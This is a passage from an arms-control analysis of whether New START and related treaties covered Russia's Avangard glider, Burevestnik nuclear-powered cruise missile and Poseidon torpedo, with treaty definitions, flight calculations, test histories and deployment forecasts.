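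A third type of payload, the manoeuvring reentry vehicle, falls between an ordinary warhead and a glider. It follows a ballistic path for almost all of its flight, then steers with fins or body lift after reentry. The technology dates from the 1960s, and the steering is usually limited to the last few minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021).

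| Payload | When it uses lift | Share of a long flight below 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reentry vehicle | Hardly at all | Very small |
| Manoeuvring reentry vehicle | In the last few minutes | Well under 10% |
| Glider (HTV-2 as planned) | From early reentry to the target | About 60% |

Gliders and manoeuvring reentry vehicles are easy to tell apart at intercontinental range, but the two designs are related. Wright and Tracy suggest that a manoeuvring reentry vehicle might be considered a glider that reenters late. The glider that the US Army and Navy chose for their current weapons is derived from a manoeuvring reentry vehicle of the 1970s. The distinction is even less clear at shorter ranges, since an efficient ballistic missile with a range under 400 km never leaves the atmosphere.

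### Between the two definitions

Under New START, a ballistic missile had to follow a ballistic trajectory over "most" of its flight path. An intercontinental glider does not qualify because it uses lift for most of the way. It does not qualify as a cruise missile either, because the treaty required cruise missiles to be self-propelled and the glider has no engine.

Reading either definition more broadly could close the gap, but both readings have problems. The weapon could be called a cruise missile on the grounds that it is self-propelled, since a rocket drives it for the first few minutes. It still would not have counted under New START, which did not limit ground-launched cruise missiles. Alternatively, the "missile" could be taken to mean only the rocket, whose burnt-out stages fall on ballistic paths. This stretches the wording too far, because the definition requires a vehicle that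 delivers a weapon, which a burnt-out stage does not do.

The gap existed even though negotiators already knew about the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, a commentary on the 1991 START treaty, shows that they had discussed "so-called boost-glide vehicles." In an agreed statement, the two sides recorded that START's ban on air-launched ballistic missiles did not cover a missile whose payload sustains flight through lift over *any* portion of its path.

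That statement can support two opposite conclusions about gliders launched from the ground. If the negotiators had to exclude gliders from one class of ballistic missile, they may have thought that gliders would otherwise belong to it. Or they may only have been spelling out their view that no glider is a ballistic missile. The second reading fits the definition better, but the statement covered only air-launched weapons, and neither reading is conclusive.

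It also raises a doubt about whether START would have banned Kinzhal, though the treaty probably would have. Russia could have argued that Kinzhal fell outside the ban because it steers with fins during reentry. This argument looks weak, because using lift to steer is different from using it to stay in the air.

### How much of the flight is ballistic

In the simulated flight of 8,100 km, the glide begins 3,100 km from the launch site, so the glide and final dive cover 5,000 km, or 62% of the distance. Even if everything before the glide were ballistic, the ballistic share would be at most 38%, too little to meet the "most" test.

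The true share is smaller, because those first 3,100 km also include the boost, the reentry and the pull-up. According to Wright and Tracy, the HTV-2's planned test route was about 7,600 km long, and the glider was to fly 75% of it below an altitude of 100 km, the usual boundary of space. That leaves 25%, or about 1,900 km, for the coast through space. A coast of that length would be 23% of the 8,100 km flight.

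| Part of the 8,100 km flight | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coasting above 100 km | about 1,900 km | 23% |
| Boost, reentry and pull-up | about 1,200 km | 15% |
| Glide and dive | 5,000 km | 62% |

The treaty does not specify whether "most" refers to distance or time, but the glide makes up most of the flight by either measure. Under the formula's assumptions, the glider slows from 6.1 to about 4 km/s over those 5,000 km in about 16 minutes. The ten minutes before the glide bring the total flight time to about 26 minutes, of which the glide is again roughly 60%.

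The answer is less certain for other flights. At 5,500 km, the shortest range for an ICBM, the same glider would coast for about 35% of the way and glide for about 44%, so neither would make up most of the flight. An engineer could also delay reentry so that the glider coasted for more than 4,050 km of the 8,100 km route, and it would then meet the definition of a ballistic missile. Russia has not published a flight profile for Avangard, but the weapon is meant to get below the interceptors early, so a long coast through space seems unlikely.

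The United States could have checked whether a Russian test flight was mostly ballistic without Russia's help, because satellites can detect the heat of a gliding vehicle. Its surface reaches well over 1,000 °C, whereas a warhead coasting through space stays below about 27 °C. Tracy and Wright calculate that even the older generation of American early-warning satellites could detect a glider for the first 19 minutes of a glide that starts at 6 km/s, or about three-quarters of its maximum glide range.

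### Why Avangard counted anyway

The case for counting Avangard avoids the question of how the glider flies. Vaddi (2019), in *Bringing Russia’s New Nuclear Weapons Into New START*, gives the core of it. Vaddi had been a member of the American delegation to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed how to carry out the treaty. With the counting rules filled in, the argument has five premises:

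1. The rocket was already a counted type. Russia puts Avangard on the UR-100N UTTKh, a Soviet-era ICBM that NATO calls the SS-19, and New START lists this missile under the name RS-18.
2. A new payload did not turn an old rocket into a new type, because the tests for a new type concerned only the rocket.
3. An ICBM in an operational silo counted as one deployed missile, and its silo as one launcher.
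4. The glider was a reentry vehicle, since it is the part of the front section that survives reentry and delivers the weapon. The definition does not require it to follow any particular path afterwards.
5. Every reentry vehicle on a deployed ICBM counted as one warhead.

An SS-19 with one Avangard counted as one toward each of the three central limits. The missile used to carry up to six ordinary warheads, so replacing them with a single glider would have lowered Russia's warhead count.

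The argument is weakest between its first two premises. An ICBM had to be a ballistic missile, but an SS-19 carrying a glider does not follow a ballistic path for most of its flight. One could therefore argue that the combination was no longer an ICBM and need not be counted. The reply is that the treaty listed and classified missiles by type, and the SS-19 had been flying ballistically since the 1970s. The US government took the same view. Vaddi cites an American official who called Avangard an existing type of ICBM, apparently meaning the rocket and glider together.

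That reply is convincing, mainly because otherwise either side could have taken any ICBM out of the count by changing its payload. Reading the glider as a reentry vehicle also follows the treaty's wording closely. Still, nobody wrote these provisions with gliders in mind. Melamed and Rusten state that New START does not address glide vehicles, but conclude that Avangards on ICBMs still count toward the 1,550 limit. Vaddi wanted the two governments to confirm the point formally and to agree on how Russia would present the glider to inspectors counting reentry vehicles.

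### What Russia accepted

Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, report that Russia acknowledged that New START covered Avangard because it covered the booster, and that Russia was applying the treaty's provisions to the weapon. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in Russia on 24–26 November 2019, and its defence ministry described this as a way of supporting the treaty.

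Some of this coverage would have applied even if Russia had rejected the American reading of the treaty. Avangard silos would have counted toward the limit of 800 whatever they held. The United States also had a strong case, based on the treaty text, for counting the missiles. Treating the glider as a warhead and finding a workable way to inspect it depended more on Russian cooperation, because the treaty body worked by consensus and could not have forced Moscow to accept the American reading.

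Russia gave up little by cooperating. On 1 July 2019, according to Vaddi, it had 524 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,461 counted warheads. It reportedly wanted no more than 60 Avangards because the heat-resistant materials were expensive. Even if Russia had added all 60 to its existing force, it would have had 584 missiles and bombers and 1,521 warheads, within both treaty limits. Russia also wanted the treaty extended, and opponents of extension in Washington were citing the new weapons as a reason to let it lapse.

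Counting Avangard through its booster may also have appealed to Moscow because Russia worried about American gliders with conventional warheads. Under the same rule, an American conventional glider on a listed ICBM would count too. If Russia had refused to count Avangard, it would have been awkward to demand that American gliders be counted. Russia has not publicly given this as its reason.

The technical review that Melamed and Rusten relied on put the earliest deployment date at 2022, but Russia announced in December 2019, a month after their paper appeared, that the first missiles were on duty. Russia planned two regiments of six missiles each at Dombarovsky. It completed the first by the end of 2021 and then began the second, which was due by 2027. Russia stopped sharing treaty data in 2023, so there is no official count of the second regiment's missiles. The two full regiments would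 have 12 gliders on 12 missiles, less than 1% of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed.

### A new rocket built only for gliders

The argument for counting Avangard would fail at its first premise if applied to a new land-based rocket that Russia had developed for gliders and never fired with an ordinary warhead. The rocket would not be on the treaty's list, and it could count as a "new type" only if it was an ICBM. But it would have glided, rather than followed a ballistic trajectory, for most of every flight. Vaddi and Acton therefore warn that future Russian gliders of intercontinental range might not count.

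Russia would not have needed a wholly new rocket, because under the 3% rule an SS-19 with a first stage 4% longer would have been a different type. If Russia had flown this longer version only with gliders, it could have argued that the old listing no longer applied. Whether a nuclear weapon with intercontinental range counted would then have depended on a change of well under a metre in the rocket, although the glider was the same.

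The United States could have replied that a rocket able to send a warhead 8,000 km on a ballistic path is a ballistic missile, even if its owner has not used it that way. This is the sensible position, but the definition refers to a missile's actual trajectory rather than its possible ones. A single test with an ordinary warhead would have made the American case much stronger, but Russia could have avoided such a test to keep the rocket out of the count. Coverage of the rocket would therefore have depended almost entirely on Russian consent.

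### A glider on Sarmat

Vaddi reports that Russia planned to move Avangard to Sarmat eventually. Sarmat is also meant to carry ordinary warheads, and it made a full ballistic flight in April 2022. That flight made it an ICBM in its own right, so the earlier argument about Avangard still applies. A Sarmat with three gliders would have counted as three warheads.

The treaty's text covered Sarmat, but through a provision that Russia had met by its choice of tests. If Russia had flown Sarmat only with gliders from the start, its status would have been as doubtful as that of a rocket built only to carry gliders. The treaty expired before either side had to apply the rule.

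### The HTV-2 flights of 2010 and 2011

The United States also tested a glider, the HTV-2. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force launched the first on 22 April 2010, two weeks after Obama and Medvedev signed New START, and the second in August 2011, six months after the treaty entered into force. Both flights failed early. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Vexing Problem* describes a flight in which the glider separated and reached Mach 20 before controllers lost the signal, leaving them with a little over nine minutes of data. The programme manager said the team did not yet know how to control the vehicle in the aerodynamic phase.

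These flights clearly did not count, because the gliders carried no weapons and were not deployed. There was also a precedent for keeping such vehicles outside a treaty. In January 1991 the United States told Soviet negotiators in writing that Pegasus, an air-launched rocket for putting satellites into orbit, was neither a weapon-delivery vehicle nor a ballistic missile. The Soviet side accepted this, according to the commentary on START.

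A deployed weapon based on the HTV-2 would have been a much harder case. The HTV-2's test rocket was built from stages of the Peacekeeper, one of the retired American ICBMs on New START's list. If the modified rocket was close enough to the original in its stages, length and diameter to be the same type, the argument for counting Avangard would have applied to the American glider too, even with a conventional warhead. If the differences were large enough to make it a new type, the United States could have argued, as Russia could in the previous case, that a rocket used only for gliders was never an ICBM.

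The U.S. Department of State told the public that the treaty did not constrain long-range conventional strike capabilities. This was true of developing and testing them but not quite true of deploying them, because a conventional warhead on a deployed ICBM counted toward the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States also held that non-nuclear gliders were outside the treaty, a position Russia did not accept.

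The question became less urgent when the United States turned to shorter-range gliders in the mid-2010s. Another American design from the same period, the Advanced Hypersonic Weapon, had a planned range of 6,000 km, just above the ICBM threshold, but flew only 3,700 km in its one successful test. So the United States never had to say openly whether its reasoning about Avangard also applied to its own weapons.

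### China's orbital test of 2021

In July 2021 China launched a glider on a rocket that took it around the world before it reentered and glided towards a site in China. American officials later put the distance at about 40,000 km and the flight time at more than 100 minutes. China was not a party to New START, so the treaty did not apply. But Russia could in principle build a similar system, and the treaty's definitions give an odd result for it.

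Even if the glider covered 8,000 km under lift, about as far as the HTV-2 could have gone, that was only a fifth of the trip. For most of the rest it coasted under gravity alone, which is physically a ballistic path even though it followed an orbit or part of one. A glider that first goes round the world therefore fits the "most of its flight path" test better than Avangard does. A Russian version based in silos would probably have met the wording of the ICBM definition even without a listed booster.

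Russia could have objected that an orbit is not what the negotiators meant by a ballistic trajectory. START's separate ban on orbital and part-orbital weapons gave this objection some support, since it suggests that the limits on ballistic missiles were not enough to deal with them. Russia's description of the vehicle would also have mattered. China's foreign ministry described the 2021 launch as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft, and a spacecraft does not deliver weapons. If Russia had given the same explanation, American inspectors would have had no declared missile to visit, and the United States would have had to take the matter to the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

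## Burevestnik and Poseidon, which met no counted definition

Avangard counted under New START because an ICBM carries it. Burevestnik and Poseidon are not carried by ICBMs. A small solid-fuel rocket launches Burevestnik from a ramp, and a booster pushes Poseidon out of its submarine, but a nuclear reactor powers each weapon for almost the whole journey. The reactor gives them strategic range but did not affect their status under the treaty, which classified weapons by how they travel and where they are based.

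### How a reactor removes the limit on range

The range of an ordinary cruise missile depends on how much fuel it can lift. In steady flight:

range ≈ (h/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(full weight / empty weight)

Here h is the energy in a kilogram of fuel, g is the acceleration due to gravity, η is the share of the energy that goes into pushing the missile forward, and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. Jet fuel holds about 43 million joules per kilogram. If η is 20% and L/D is 6, which are reasonable guesses for a small cruise missile, a missile that is 35% fuel by weight flies about 2,300 km. To fly 6,300 km, it would have to be 70% fuel, leaving 30% for the engine, airframe and warhead.

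Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases nearly two million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of jet fuel. A nuclear-powered missile therefore weighs almost the same at the end of a flight as at the start, so the formula doesn't limit its range. Its range is its speed multiplied by how long its engine, structure and guidance keep working.

The most detailed public account of both weapons is Jill Hruby's *An Open-Source Technical Review* (2019), on which Melamed and Rusten based their forecasts. Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the American Tomahawk cruise missile needs about 800 kilowatts of power. A missile that flew for 15 hours at that power would burn about five tonnes of jet fuel, several times the Tomahawk's weight. With a reactor, it would use up less than ten grams of uranium, even with a very inefficient engine.

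The difficulty is building a reactor light enough to fly and able to survive its own heat. Hruby describes Burevestnik's engine as a ramjet, which has no moving parts. The reactor heats incoming air to 1,400 to 1,600 °C, and the air rushes out of the back. But a ramjet relies on the missile's forward speed to compress the air, and Burevestnik flies below the speed of sound. At 80% of the speed of sound, even an ideal ramjet turns only about 11% of the heat into mechanical energy, and less than that into useful thrust. A missile with the Tomahawk's power needs would require a reactor of about 12 megawatts. This is possible, since Hruby gives a range of 1 to 20 megawatts for modern small reactors. But a turbojet, which has a mechanical compressor, would need much less reactor power. It is unclear from public evidence which engine Russia chose.

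It is also unclear whether the air passes directly through the reactor. If it does, any crack in the fuel would release radioactive material into the exhaust. A closed loop, in which a separate coolant carries the heat to the air, would be cleaner but heavier. Hruby doubts that Russia intends to spread radioactivity around the globe and considers a closed loop more plausible. Nilsen's *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»* (2026), a Barents Observer report on preparations for new tests, mentions a belief that the missile may leave a radioactive trail in flight.

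The United States tried a dirtier version of the idea in Project Pluto, which ran from the late 1950s until 1964. The planned missile would have flown for months at three to five times the speed of sound, carrying an unshielded reactor and dropping several nuclear weapons along the way. A test reactor ran on the ground for about five minutes in May 1964. Burevestnik is slower and is meant to fly for a day or two, so Pluto's cancellation is weak evidence that Burevestnik cannot work.

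Nuclear propulsion is much better established under water. A reactor doesn't need oxygen as burning fuel does, so nuclear submarines have been able to cross oceans submerged since the 1950s. Poseidon's new feature is the size of its power plant, which Putin claimed in 2018 was 100 times smaller than the reactors in modern submarines and reached full power 200 times faster. Some reports say the reactor is cooled by gas, and others say by liquid metal, probably a mixture of lead and bismuth, which could make it quieter.

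### What Burevestnik could do that an ICBM cannot

Burevestnik's main advantage is its choice of route. In the video Putin showed in 2018, it weaves through defences in the Atlantic and then rounds South America to reach the US West Coast. It is also meant to fly low, where the curve of the Earth hides it from ground-based radars. A radar on a 30-metre mast can detect a missile flying at 50 metres only within about 50 km.

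These advantages have limits. Radar aircraft look down from above and can see much further than ground radar can, and a subsonic missile is an easy target for a fighter once it is found. Ukraine has regularly shot down Russian subsonic cruise missiles. A 15-hour flight also gives the defender many more chances to intercept the missile than an ICBM's half-hour flight does. Shooting the missile down could scatter radioactive material from its reactor over people below, but this would do much less harm than a nuclear explosion.

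Its yield and the number of warheads it would carry are unknown. Hruby quotes the Russian military expert Alexei Leonkov, who called it a weapon of retaliation that Russia would use after its ICBMs, to destroy whatever was left. A weapon with that role could be slow, but it is unclear why Russia would need it, since several hundred ICBM and submarine warheads would have arrived half a day earlier.

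The Atlantic Council's *Russia’s Exotic Nuclear Weapons and Implications for the United States and NATO* (2020) records a general form of this objection, that the new systems would not change much because the United States and its allies were already vulnerable to Russian nuclear forces. The best reply is that Burevestnik is insurance against American defences that do not exist yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2021) reports this explanation alongside the view that Russia was seeking a measure of superiority. Insurance seems the more plausible motive, because a handful of slow missiles would not give Russia superiority.

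The institutions that build the missile may also be part of the reason for the programme. In *Busting the Burevestnik*, a podcast episode about the missile's probable base, Lewis and Eveleth (2024) discuss bureaucratic politics as one reason for developing such an odd weapon.

### Poseidon's shrinking numbers

The reported speed and warhead yield of Poseidon have fallen over time. A design sheet shown on Russian television in November 2015, perhaps as a deliberate leak, gave a speed of 100 knots (185 km/h), and early reports put the warhead at 50 to 100 megatons. By 2018, Russian media were reporting 60 to 70 knots and 2 megatons. The claimed depth of 1,000 metres stayed the same, and Hruby considers it the most credible of the original figures.

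The later, lower estimates of Poseidon's speed and yield are more physically plausible. The power needed to push an object through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a torpedo needs three to five times as much power to travel at 100 knots as at 60 or 70. Limited space makes a very large warhead less plausible too. On the design sheet, the warhead occupies a cylinder 1.5 metres wide and 4 metres long, about a quarter of the volume of the Soviet Tsar Bomba, which was 2.1 metres wide and 8 metres long and, at 50 megatons, the largest bomb ever detonated. A 2-megaton warhead would still have more than a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

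Poseidon would take more than three days to cover its full range of 10,000 km at its reported speed of 60 knots. Hruby estimates that it would take 40 hours or more to reach an American coast from a launch in safe waters. It would probably be noisy enough to detect at 60 knots, although Putin called it quiet. It would still be hard to stop, because American forces have little that can catch something so fast and so deep.

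Russian sources have described two kinds of target for Poseidon. The original one was coastal cities, which it would attack after a nuclear war had started. Some reports said that it would have a cobalt casing to increase radioactive contamination, and that its explosion would cause a tsunami. The tsunami is doubtful, because waves from an explosion have much shorter wavelengths than those from an earthquake and lose much of their energy on the shallow shelf before reaching the shore. Contamination of a harbour and the city around it is a more realistic threat.

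Putin later added aircraft carrier groups to Poseidon's intended targets. A carrier moving at 30 knots can travel more than 2,000 km in 40 hours, so a Poseidon launched from far away would need updates on the carrier's position, but radio does not reach a depth of 1,000 metres. Some reports mention a sonar in the nose, which would help only near the target. Russia also has faster weapons for attacking ships, including Kinzhal.

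Melamed and Rusten ask whether Poseidon would strengthen deterrence as a second-strike weapon or threaten a surprise first strike on the other side's leadership. Its slowness suggests the second-strike role. A surprise attack would be more plausible if Russia could station the weapon offshore in advance, which would require it to wait quietly for long periods and still receive orders. The Barents Observer has reported in headlines one expert's view that Poseidon is primarily a psychological weapon, and on the available evidence that fairly describes its value so far.

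### A cruise missile that no treaty limited

Burevestnik fits New START's definition of a cruise missile because it is unmanned, propels itself, delivers a weapon, and relies on lift from its wings for most of its flight. The definition does not restrict the power source.

This did not make Burevestnik count under New START. The treaty covered a cruise missile only if a bomber carried it, and Russia launches Burevestnik from the ground. The INF Treaty, in force from 1988 until August 2019, covered ground-launched cruise missiles, but only those with ranges up to 5,500 km, because the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating separately about longer-range weapons. Those negotiations produced limits on ICBMs, with ranges above 5,500 km, but none on ground-launched cruise missiles.

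| Nuclear cruise missile | Treatment while both treaties were in force (2011–2019) |
|---|---|
| Ground-launched, 500–5,500 km | Banned by the INF Treaty |
| Ground-launched, over 5,500 km | Neither banned nor counted |
| Air-launched, over 600 km | Not counted itself, but made its carrier a heavy bomber |
| Launched from a ship or submarine | Neither banned nor counted |

Perversely, a ground-launched nuclear cruise missile with a range of 5,000 km was illegal, but one with a range of 6,000 km was legal in any number.

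The gap was probably not obvious in 1987 or 2010, because neither country had a weapon that fell into it. The United States had once had one, the Snark, a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly about 10,000 km on ordinary fuel and was briefly on duty in Maine in 1961. It weighed more than 20 tonnes, was notoriously inaccurate, and became obsolete as soon as ICBMs worked. SALT II's protocol of 1979 would have closed the gap until the end of 1981 by barring both sides from deploying ground-launched cruise missiles with a range over 600 km, with no upper limit. Like the rest of SALT II, it never entered into force.

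### Range "until fuel exhaustion"

New START defined the range of an air-launched cruise missile as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode "until fuel exhaustion". The INF Treaty defined range the same way for ground-launched cruise missiles. The definition makes sense for a missile with a fuel tank, but the fuel in a reactor that uses a few grams of uranium a day could outlast every other part of the missile. Read literally, it would then give a range of many times the Earth's circumference.

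The absurd figure would have caused little trouble in practice. The only question was whether a missile's range exceeded 600 km under New START or 5,500 km under the INF Treaty, and a working Burevestnik easily exceeds both thresholds however one measures its range.

A Burevestnik that did not work was a harder case. The INF Treaty was still in force for the early tests, and the best-known of those flights lasted about two minutes. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range by what its design could do, so Russia could rely on a capability it had not yet demonstrated to place the weapon beyond the 5,500 km ceiling. If the treaty had instead used the longest distance flown in a test, as it did for new types of ballistic missile, the United States could have argued that Russia had not shown the weapon to exceed that ceiling. Even under the cruise missile rule, the United States could have answered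 that a design with a string of crashes had no proven capability.

### If a bomber had carried Burevestnik

Hruby mentions limited speculation that a MiG-31 could carry Burevestnik, along with published images of what might be the missile on such an aircraft. There is no good evidence that Russia plans this, but the hypothetical case shows that a missile's treatment under New START depended largely on its carrier.

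Burevestnik would have been an air-launched cruise missile if Russia had flight-tested it from an aircraft, with a range far above 600 km and a nuclear warhead. Any airplane equipped for it would then have been a heavy bomber, whatever the airplane's own range. A MiG-31 would therefore have counted as a heavy bomber if equipped for Burevestnik, but not if equipped for Kinzhal.

If Russia had put Burevestnik on a Tu-95MS or Tu-160 instead, its warhead total under the treaty would not have changed, since each of those aircraft already counted as one warhead. A single air launch would not have brought the ground-based missiles into the count either. They would have belonged to a type of air-launched cruise missile, but New START counted bombers rather than the missiles themselves, so missiles on ground launchers would have added nothing to the total.

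Hruby also says Burevestnik might release its warheads at several places along its route. A vehicle that did this and flew on would behave more like a bomber than a missile. It still could not have counted as a bomber, because bombers under the treaty had to be crewed aircraft.

### Testing Poseidon against the definitions

Among New START's definitions, Poseidon comes closest to that of an SLBM, but it does not meet any of them.

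| Treaty term | What it required | How Poseidon compares |
|---|---|---|
| SLBM | A ballistic missile with a range over 600 km, of a type carried in or launched from a submarine | The range and the submarine fit, but it is not a ballistic missile |
| Cruise missile | Flight on aerodynamic lift | It moves through water, not air |
| Launcher | A device that holds and launches an ICBM or SLBM | Its tube holds neither |
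| Weapon-delivery vehicle | A ballistic or cruise missile used to deliver a weapon | It is neither kind of missile |

New START had no catch-all category for weapons that fell outside its other definitions. The term "weapon-delivery vehicle" would describe Poseidon in plain English, but the Protocol defined it only for ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, and used it in the definitions of those two. The treaty set no separate limit on weapon-delivery vehicles.

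Poseidon would not be a "ballistic missile" either, even if it were called a missile and its course a trajectory, because a ballistic path is unpowered and Poseidon's engine runs all the way to the target.

The submarines that carry Poseidon also fell outside the count. According to Nilsen, the *Khabarovsk* has the same basic hull design as Russia's Borei-class missile submarines but is much shorter, because it has no section for ballistic missiles. A Borei can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so a fully loaded one counted as 16 missiles toward the limit of 700 and 96 warheads toward the limit of 1,550. The *Khabarovsk*, with a reported six Poseidons, would have added nothing to either total.

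Russia's state armament programme called for 32 Poseidons between 2018 and 2027. New START's definitions of counted weapons did not cover Poseidon at all, but the planned number was small. If all 32 had entered service while the treaty was in force and counted as one warhead each, they would have taken up about 2% of its 1,550-warhead limit. Whether the United States could have demanded talks about Poseidon as a "new kind" of arm was a separate question.

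### Does the Seabed Treaty ban a torpedo?

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 is another possible limit on an underwater nuclear weapon. Its parties, which include Russia and the United States, promised not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. The ban also covers structures and launching installations designed for storing, testing or using such weapons.

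The 1971 Seabed Treaty does not cover a torpedo moving through the ocean, because the torpedo is not on the seabed. A treaty that covered such a torpedo would also cover every submarine armed with nuclear missiles, and neither superpower would have signed that in 1971.

Hruby mentions reports of a seabed version of Poseidon called Skif. A submarine or ship would place the weapon in a container on the ocean floor, and Russia would activate it later. These reports are rare and poorly corroborated. If Skif exists and Russia deploys it in the open ocean, it would quite clearly break the Seabed Treaty, because the container is a facility designed for storing and launching a nuclear weapon.

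Russia would have two ways round the ban. The treaty does not stop a country from using the seabed within 12 nautical miles of its own coast, and a torpedo with a range of 10,000 km could reach the United States from there. Russia could also have Poseidon settle on the bottom without a container and wait there until ordered to move on. When the United States joined the treaty, it took the view that submarines and other vehicles able to navigate above the seabed are like ships, and may anchor or rest on the bottom. The Americans were thinking of their own submarines, but Russia could cite the same view to defend a parked Poseidon. One could reply that a submarine resting on the bottom has a crew and will leave, while an unmanned weapon left for months has in effect been placed there. That seems the better reading, though no court or treaty body has ruled on it.

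The older bans on seabed launchers in SALT II and START would not have covered a container for Poseidon either. They applied to launchers of ballistic and cruise missiles, and Poseidon is a torpedo, which is also why New START did not cover it.

### Burevestnik's tests from 2016 to 2019

Russia reportedly began developing Burevestnik in 2011 and was testing it by June 2016. Hruby found that press reports, apparently backed by US intelligence, broadly agreed that Russia had tested it 13 times by 2019, with only two partial successes.

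In the first partial success, in November 2017, the missile took off from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, flew for about two minutes and came down in the Barents Sea. Four months later, Putin told parliament that a launch in late 2017 had succeeded and that the missile's nuclear engine had reached its design power. Both accounts could be true if the engine started properly and Russia meant the flight to end in the sea, but a two-minute flight does not demonstrate almost unlimited range. The second partial success, on 29 January 2019 at the Kapustin Yar range in southern Russia, was an engine test that may not have included a reactor.

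Hruby also repeats a belief that a test in September 2017 caused a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106 that originated between the Volga and the Urals. That belief is probably wrong, because the cloud contained almost nothing but ruthenium, and a broken reactor would have released many other fission products. A plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel is a much more likely source.

### The Nyonoksa accident

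On 8 August 2019, an explosion on a sea platform near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea, killed at least five scientists from VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute. Two or more others may have died, and Vaddi, writing a few days later, gives a total of seven. In the nearby town of Severodvinsk, radiation rose to between four and 16 times its normal level for about two hours.

Russian officials first described a test of a liquid-fuel rocket engine and then added an "isotope power source". Outsiders suggested that it was a Burevestnik test, or that it involved a reactor for Poseidon or a small radioactive heater for Tsirkon. Hruby considers the heater unlikely because of the isotopes found in patients and at weather stations. The weather service detected short-lived isotopes of elements such as barium and strontium, which come from a very recent nuclear reaction. A heater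 powered by slow radioactive decay would not have produced them.

In October 2019, the American diplomat Thomas DiNanno told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion during an attempt to recover a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The missile had been lying on the bed of the White Sea since a failed test in early 2018. This account fits the isotopes, the sea platform and the presence of nuclear scientists better than the other explanations do. Russia has never confirmed it, and the American government did not publish its evidence.

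### The long flight of October 2025

Russia resumed testing Burevestnik on Novaya Zemlya after a pause. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) describes radar satellite images showing signs of preparations for a launch on 16 August 2021 at a recently renovated site. In October 2023 Putin announced a successful test. *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (Associated Press, 2023) notes that many Western experts were sceptical about the missile.

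Russia tested a Burevestnik on 21 October 2025. Five days later General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on nuclear power. The head of Norway's military intelligence service confirmed that Russia had launched it from Novaya Zemlya, but Russia is the only source for the distance, the flight time and the reactor's performance.

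The Russian figures are consistent with each other. They give an average speed of about 930 km/h, roughly 80% of the speed of sound in cold air, as expected for a subsonic cruise missile. The duration matters more than the distance, because a missile of this kind could not carry enough ordinary fuel to fly for 15 hours. If the flight lasted that long, the reactor worked. The distance is about twice the direct route from the launch site to Washington, which would leave plenty of range for detours. But one long test flight after many failures is weak evidence that the weapon is reliable.

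Russia seems to have prepared for further tests in 2026. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, had reached the Rogachevo airfield on Novaya Zemlya by 23 August. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told the outlet that this could point to a new Burevestnik test. Nilsen notes that the Il-976s can also detect radiation. Satellite images showed an A-50U radar aircraft at Rogachevo too, about 170 km south of the Pankovo launch site. These reports do not establish that a launch followed.

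A probable Burevestnik base was already under construction in 2024. Eveleth found it in commercial satellite images, about 300 miles north of Moscow and beside one of Russia's national nuclear storage sites. Lewis and Eveleth discuss why Russia would put such a dangerous missile so close to large cities. The storage site at least partly explains the choice, since the warheads would not have to travel far. Building a base for a missile that had barely flown suggests that the government had committed to fielding it well before the October 2025 test.

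### Poseidon's tests and its submarines

Work on Poseidon began before the 2015 leak. Satellite images show Russia modifying a test submarine, the *Sarov*, as early as 2007 and loading it with what look like dummy Poseidons from 2012. Construction of the *Khabarovsk* began in July 2014. In July 2018 Russia announced that laboratory testing had ended, and in December Russian media reported that sea tests of the reactor inside a drone's hull had begun.

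In late October 2025, about a week after the long Burevestnik flight, Putin announced a successful Poseidon test. He said a submarine had launched the weapon with its booster, and the reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time". He gave no distance, speed or duration, so the public claim is much weaker than the one for Burevestnik. The test came seven years after the weapon's public unveiling, and Putin said it was the first time both steps had worked.

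The *Belgorod*, a much larger submarine that Russia modified for special missions, has carried Poseidon into Arctic waters for testing. It can reportedly hold six Poseidons. In March 2019 TASS reported that the submarine would be on combat duty in 2020, but the navy did not receive it until July 2022.

The *Khabarovsk* is the first submarine designed from the start to carry Poseidon. Russia launched it on 1 November 2025, and Russian military blogs reported that it first put to sea on 17 August 2026. It is due to join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is still building a base for the weapon. Work on a sister ship, the *Orenburg*, began in 2025, and Russia plans a third.

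At a meeting with sailors in St Petersburg on 26 July 2026, Putin said Poseidon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). The *Khabarovsk* had not yet begun sea trials, which usually take many months for a new submarine, so Poseidon is unlikely to be deployed on it by December 2026. The *Belgorod* could in principle take a few weapons earlier.

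### The 2019 forecasts against the record

In 2019, American forecasts put the weapons in service later than Russia planned. Melamed and Rusten expected neither weapon to be in service before 2026. Vaddi reported that US intelligence officials did not expect Poseidon before 2027.

| | Russian plan or report in 2019 | Hruby's forecast | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burevestnik | Ready to deploy in 2025 | After 2030, "if ever" | Apparent preparations for more tests in August |
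| Poseidon | 32 weapons by 2027 | 2027 or later | "Final stages" in July, according to Putin |
| *Khabarovsk* class | In operation in 2022 | No separate forecast | First submarine on sea trials in August |

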